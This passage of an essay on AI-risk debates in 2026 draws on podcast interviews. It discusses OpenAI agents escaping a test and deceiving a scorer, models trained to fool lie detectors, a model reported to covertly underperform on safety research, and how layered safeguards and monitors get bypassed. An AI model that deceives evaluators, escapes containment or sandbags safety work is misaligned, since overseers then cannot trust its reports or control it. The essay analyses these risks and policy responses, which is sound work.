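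People disagree about what to call the incident. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Democracy Now! in July that OpenAI's agent was a "canary in the coal mine", and that AI systems now have their own goals and can pursue them. FLI later released two podcast episodes on the subject. *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, with Tegmark, came out on 13 November, and *What the Hugging Face Incident Reveals About AI Agent Swarms*, with Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, followed on 25 November. The title of Tegmark's episode connects the incident directly to loss of control. FLI's pages for the episodes have no show notes, and a title is too little evidence to attribute a particular conclusion to either man.

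Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the talk of rogue machines is a distraction. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the escape. She argued that OpenAI benefits when people discuss autonomy and intent, because this makes its models look powerful and the company look less responsible. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly called the explanation of the "swarms" relatively mundane in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*.

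Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but poor containment only explains how the agents got out, not why so many of them put so much effort into deceiving a scorer. Cotra's account is that they were trying to get a good mark, which explains the deception without requiring any desire for power or freedom. This motive is still relevant to the sudden pathway, because a system doesn't have to hate people to do something its developers would never have allowed. The incident weakens Gleave's earlier point about the lack of evidence for bad inclinations. It is much weaker evidence that agents would hide their abilities for months and resist being switched off, both of which the full scenario also requires.

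### Why tests before release miss real behaviour

OpenAI found this problem during a test, but a model can also pass its tests and then behave differently in use, a case Carina Prunkl discussed with Docker in April 2026. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's podcast feed, tests before release often miss real-world behaviour, and systems can solve hard coding and mathematics problems and still fail at simple tasks.

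That unevenness makes AI harder to test. If a person can solve hard equations, an examiner can assume they can count. With AI, a good result on one task is weaker evidence about another, so testers have to cover many more cases. People also use a released model in situations that no tester thought of, with other software attached and for much longer than the tests ran.

Rare failures are hard to find even when the test resembles real use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it. If people then give the model a million tasks a day, the model will do it about ten times a day. Testers can improve their odds by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, but red teams find the weaknesses they think to look for. Layered safeguards are a sensible response if no single test is reliable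 enough. Prunkl's interview also covers both red teaming and layered safeguards.

### How much protection layers give

Defence in depth is attractive because several imperfect safeguards can together stop nearly all attacks if they fail independently. For example, one safeguard might check a model's inputs, another its outputs, and a third its reasoning. If each misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if they also share a weakness that defeats all three 5% of the time, the total rises to 5% plus 0.1% of the remaining 95%, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times higher.

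| Safeguards | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| One, missing 10% | 10% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a 5% shared weakness | 5.1% |
| Four, with the same 5% shared weakness | 5.0% |
| Three, with the shared weakness cut to 1% | 1.1% |

Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness achieves almost nothing, but reducing the weakness helps a lot. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that current layers are "extremely correlated" because developers often build them from the same model or a handful of models. Attacks that work on one model tend to work on others, even when they have different designs and training data.

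Gleave also wanted to keep attackers from learning which layer had stopped them. A 12-digit PIN has a trillion possibilities, but a thief who can find out which digit is wrong can solve it one digit at a time, in at most 120 guesses. FAR.AI's researchers broke through the layered defences of leading models partly because the systems revealed this kind of information. Gleave found this fairly encouraging, since many of the failures came from careless implementation rather than a flaw in the basic method. But he thought developers were practising "just-in-time safety", building a defence only when a dangerous model was nearly ready for release, although the trend had made the need obvious much earlier.

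An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even if only 0.1% of attacks get through. Gleave was therefore most optimistic about an AI with one session, no long-term memory and no way to coordinate with others. He was much less confident about a company that lets thousands of agents run any code they like inside a closed environment and checks only what comes out. The Hugging Face incident, nine months later, was much closer to this second case.

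### Whether safety methods will scale

Layers of protection give people more time, but someone still has to fix the models. Docker asked Goertzel whether aligning AI with human values makes sense at all, and his interview with Ammann has a chapter on scaling oversight, the problem of checking AI's work as it becomes too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided.

Gleave described an experiment in which FAR.AI trained models against lie detectors, which are other models trained to recognise deception. The result depended on details of the training, such as how freely the model could explore new behaviour. In some set-ups, deception fell sharply and the models became more honest in general. In others, they learned to fool the detector, which would have left developers with a deceptive model that scored well for honesty. Early results suggested that larger detectors are more accurate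 and that larger models aren't necessarily harder to catch, though he wanted more data. He expected such methods to work up to human-level AI and probably a little beyond, after which people can no longer reliably judge the answers they are grading.

He also doubted that safety and capabilities can be treated as two lines on a graph, one of which has to keep up with the other. Nobody knows what units to use for either, and a change of scale can make two converging lines diverge. He thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was probably better aligned than Claude Opus 3 in absolute terms, but that capabilities had improved more than safety. He would hold a more capable model to a higher standard because it can do more harm when it misbehaves. A more practical test of keeping pace is whether developers can check each new model well enough for the work they plan to give it.

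That work increasingly includes safety research. If AI speeds up everything else, it may have to speed up alignment too for alignment to keep pace. But in November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks.

A model that does weak work on safety tasks might object to those particular tasks rather than want alignment research to fail. Some safety research involves making models misbehave on purpose, as with the hostile copies Gleave suggested.

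For anyone who hopes to hand alignment research to AI, a model's failure to disclose that it is underperforming is worse than the poor work itself. Researchers can work around a refusal, but if a model underperforms without saying so, they may conclude that the problem is hard and abandon a good idea. One way to detect this is to give the model equally hard tasks with and without a safety purpose and compare the results, which a company can't do if it runs only the safety tasks.

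## Why companies race and what rules or agreements could work

A company that looks for hidden underperformance uses time and computing power, while a rival can put the same resources into a stronger model. Docker tends to raise this problem by taking the companies' side. In the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, from late 2024, Leahy said that no private company should be building AGI. "But Connor, what if others are racing to build AGI before you?" Docker asked. He was partly joking, but he then made the argument seriously, saying that if we don't build it safely, someone else will build it unsafely.

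Leahy answered that people who reason this way may be responding rationally to their incentives, but they still cause the danger. A company that slows down drops out of the race, and staff who worry enough resign, so the people left in charge are the ones who worry least. He therefore gives their reassurances no more weight than an oil executive's opinion on climate change. That is a good reason to discount them, but campaigners are selected in a similar way, since few people who think the risk is small will start an organisation to fight it.

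Leahy thought a company head who truly wanted to stop racing would ask the president, the United Nations, unions and newspapers to help stop everyone at once. Docker pointed out that some of them had already gone to the US government, and asked how that was different. Leahy accused them of hiding what they believe. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI threatened humanity's survival. According to Leahy, when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this and assumed it was about jobs, Altman said that was exactly what he had meant. Leahy exaggerated a little. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman talked about jobs without correcting the senator, and later said his worst fear was that the industry would do the world significant harm.

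### What the companies want

Leahy compared AI companies to tobacco companies, which stalled by asking for more studies, more committees and self-regulation. Docker thought the analogy might not hold, because tobacco companies only wanted money, while the heads of AGI companies also want to create "a beautiful world for mankind". Leahy agreed. *The Compendium*, an introduction to AI risk that he wrote with Andrea Miotti and others, sorts the people building AGI into five overlapping groups.

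| Group | What they want | Leahy's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Utopists | To build AGI themselves and use it to create an ideal world | Anthropic, many people at OpenAI |
| Big tech | Power | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Accelerationists | New technology of every kind, as a good in itself | Some libertarians |
| Zealots | AI in humanity's place | A few well-known researchers |
| Opportunists | Money and influence | People who used to work on blockchain |

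These are an opponent's labels, and few people at Anthropic would call themselves "utopists". But motives affect which rules will work. A fine is less likely to deter someone who expects to save the world by building AGI first than someone who wants money. Docker asked whether big tech's growing influence might therefore be good news, since companies that care about profit may prefer selling a useful chatbot to taking large risks. Leahy said that such companies are more predictable and so easier to regulate, but that this helps only if AGI is far off.

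The journalist Garrison Lovely was the guest on the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us*, released on 13 October 2026. The title, at least, suggests that companies are racing for the money to be made from replacing workers.

After leaving OpenAI, former safety researcher Steven Adler called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In December 2025, he and Docker discussed race dynamics for about 17 minutes in the Future of Life Institute episode *Why the AI Race Undermines Safety*. They also discussed models that outsmart safety tests and the audits companies might need before training a superintelligent model.

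A company that is slightly behind in the race has a reason to test less and to explain away bad results, because thorough testing delays a release and a failed test delays it further. An audit before training avoids some of this pressure, since the company has not yet paid for the training run and can more easily accept a refusal.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

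| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains one point by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator catches racing with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. This lowers the average payoff from racing by *pF*. Caution is better against a cautious rival if 3 > 4 − *pF*, and against a racing rival if 1 > 2 − *pF*. Both conditions simplify to *pF* > 1. A penalty of 2 therefore deters racing only if the regulator catches more than half of violations, but with a penalty of 10, catching slightly more than a tenth is enough.

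Leahy told Docker, "This is not a prisoner's dilemma." In his view, nobody can control the AGI that a race produces, so if China races everyone dies, and if the US races too everyone dies slightly sooner. The model can include some of this danger if we suppose that any race, with one company or two, has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster worth zero to both. A's payoff from racing alone then falls from 4 to 2.4, so A does better to be cautious if B is cautious, which is worth 3. But if B is already racing, A still does better to race, because racing is worth 1.2 and caution only 0.6.

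Each company now wants to do whatever the other does. Leahy is right that this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but A should still be cautious only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be cautious too. Wagman (2026) argues similarly in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for the two countries only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained. Leahy avoids this problem because he thinks disaster is almost certain, which leaves almost nothing to gain by racing, but someone who puts the danger at 40% still faces it.

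The model includes only the two companies, although the public bears most of the risk. It has only one round, whereas real companies can watch each other for years and become more cautious when a rival does. It also assumes that the regulator can still collect the penalty after the race. A company that wins a race to superintelligence may be too powerful to fine, so penalties probably have to come early, for example when a company starts an illegal training run.

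### Banning superintelligence

In February 2026, Miotti and Docker discussed a worldwide ban, lobbying and tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Tobacco shows how long an industry can delay rules, but it is a weak precedent for a ban because governments reduced smoking with taxes, health warnings and limits on advertising, and nearly all of them still let adults buy cigarettes. Governments could also count deaths from lung cancer, whereas the harm Miotti fears has no past cases to measure.

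Miotti had explained an earlier version of his plan in the 2024 episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Under the plan, nobody would develop superintelligence for at least 20 years, while governments built institutions and scientists learned to predict what an AI system can do before anyone trains it. Developers could not use AI systems to improve other AI systems, or build systems able to break out of their computing environment. Other AI development would continue, and Miotti expected it to automate most work even under these limits. He admitted that the line on self-improvement is blurry, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up work on the next ones.

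Docker objected that controlling what everyone on Earth can develop might require an unacceptable level of "authoritarian control". Miotti replied that people can't build nuclear weapons in their backyards either, and are glad of it. He also argued that letting dangerous AI spread would eventually require far more surveillance, because governments would have to watch every house instead of a few data centres. This reply is strong only if dangerous AI needs large data centres.

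When Docker asked how the US and China would ever agree, given how weakly international law is enforced, Miotti cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a mixed example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

### Checking that nobody cheats

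Docker then asked Miotti, "How do you trust but verify?" and pressed him harder than he had pressed Goertzel on alignment. Miotti said the political agreement has to come first, but that AI is fairly easy to monitor. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and a handful of companies make the chips. Researchers are also working on chips that could check whether a training run has a valid licence.

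Miotti would also cap the computing power of each data centre, so that inspectors know how long a cheater would need to train a banned model. As an invented example, suppose the model requires 10²⁸ calculations and the cap is 10²⁰ a second. Training it in one data centre would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice.

Docker asked about a developer that secretly spreads its training over a hundred data centres. If the centres worked together perfectly, they would finish in about 12 days. Miotti answered that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that countries could sanction anyone who tried it. His first point weakens as engineers improve those connections. Better training methods have the same effect as extra chips, so the cap on computing power would also have to keep falling.

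Docker then asked what happens if AI improves mainly by thinking for longer when it answers, which a limit on training would miss. Miotti said this "challenges" the approach but "doesn't invalidate it". He would add a direct test that compares AI systems with human remote workers on the same jobs. A system that did better than the workers would count as crossing the legal threshold, however little computing power it had used.

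Countries with no leading AI company also need a reason to join an agreement. Docker asked what Nigeria would gain by signing, and Miotti proposed an international laboratory that would share its results with members. But Docker pointed out that much of this research would be dangerous if misused, so Nigeria might never receive it. Miotti replied that the laboratory could release some results only to member governments. That would help, but members would still have to trust whoever decides what is safe to share.

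### Building tools instead of replacements

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, Docker's employer, wants companies to build AI for particular purposes and keep people in control of it. According to the institute's notes for his 2026 interview with Docker, he sees races for users' attention and emotional attachment as well as for automation and superintelligence. His remedies include legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

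Customers may prefer AI that replaces workers, since an employer who can buy an AI that does a whole job has little reason to buy one that helps a worker do it. A general-purpose tool can also become an agent once someone connects it to other software. Liability is a partial answer. It works like the penalty *F* in the race model, because a company that pays for the damage its agents do has a reason to limit them. It works best for harms a company can afford to pay for, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

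Tools can also be dangerous. Miotti's favourite example of a safe, limited system is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but he told Docker that a more powerful version could help someone design a pathogen. Aguirre's approach would still make loss of control less likely, and the limits on access address some of the remaining danger.

### Preparing without deciding yet

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI proposes "radical optionality", which means preparing governments to act on advanced AI without committing them to rules that may turn out to be wrong. In his interview with Docker, he discussed reporting requirements, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and hiring more technical staff. His approach makes sense when forecasts of AI progress differ by years, because a rule written for today's systems may soon be useless.

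The Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the interview includes nearly five minutes on "Industry convenience concerns". Leahy's view makes the worry easy to understand, since he thinks industries stall by asking for more evaluations before regulation. But a government can't enforce even Miotti's ban unless it has inspectors who understand AI and requires companies to report what they are training. Optionality looks like delay at first, but it differs from delay if the government also says in advance what evidence would make it act. For example, a law could require a pause if a model copied itself outside its test environment.

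### The case against slowing down

The clearest opposition comes from the US government. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a summit in New Delhi that the future is "something to be built, not awaited" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the speech as rejecting global governance in favour of each country controlling its own AI.

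Someone who takes the risks seriously can still hold this view. If AI would bring better medicine and faster growth, delaying it does harm, much of it to people who are ill now. A treaty restrains only the states that keep it, so the most careful countries could fall behind. And an agency able to inspect every large data centre and stop work there would itself be extremely powerful.

Docker takes the China version of this argument seriously. He told Leahy that he wouldn't want the Chinese government's philosophy to "rule the world forever", and called the argument "live". Leahy agreed that it was live but said it was wrong, because a race would produce an AGI that neither country controlled. Others doubt that China is the main source of pressure. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China won't slow down if America does "complete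 BS". Thorbecke writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that Silicon Valley's AI companies seem to face the strongest pressure from one another. If that is right, American law could remove much of the pressure without China's help.

How much we would lose by delaying AI depends on what a rule stops. Halting all AI development would mean giving up very large benefits, whereas banning only superintelligence would leave most medical AI untouched. The fear of an agency with too much power is harder to answer, although the winner of an unrestricted race might have even more power.

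### A deal between the US and China

Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The Future of Life Institute posted her episode, *What Would a US-China AI Deal Look Like?*, on 23 September 2026 without a summary of her terms. Her campaign helped bring about a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined. An AI treaty without the US and China would have the same problem.

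Rivals have sometimes done better with narrower deals. In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors check that it was done. Missiles are much easier to count than training runs, but the treaty shows that verification can replace some trust. Wagman's proposed pact follows the same idea, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

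The US and Chinese governments have struggled to discuss the same subject. At their first AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the US to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants new talks to aim for limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this treats the dialogue like an arms-control negotiation. A smaller first step, such as warning each other about runaway agents, would be easier to agree on but do little to slow a race.

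### Where matters stand in December 2026

Pressure for rules grew after the Hugging Face incident in July. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

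The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

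In the race model, good auditors raise *p*, but the penalty *F* is zero apart from embarrassment and lost customers. The audits could still help companies that would be cautious if they knew their rivals were. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which could supply the missing penalty.

The talks between Trump and Xi Jinping have produced less. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, and the two governments had said they would resume official safety talks after a two-year gap. When the Washington summit ended on 25 September, the firm result was a two-month extension of the trade truce, along with what *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) called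 "warm words".
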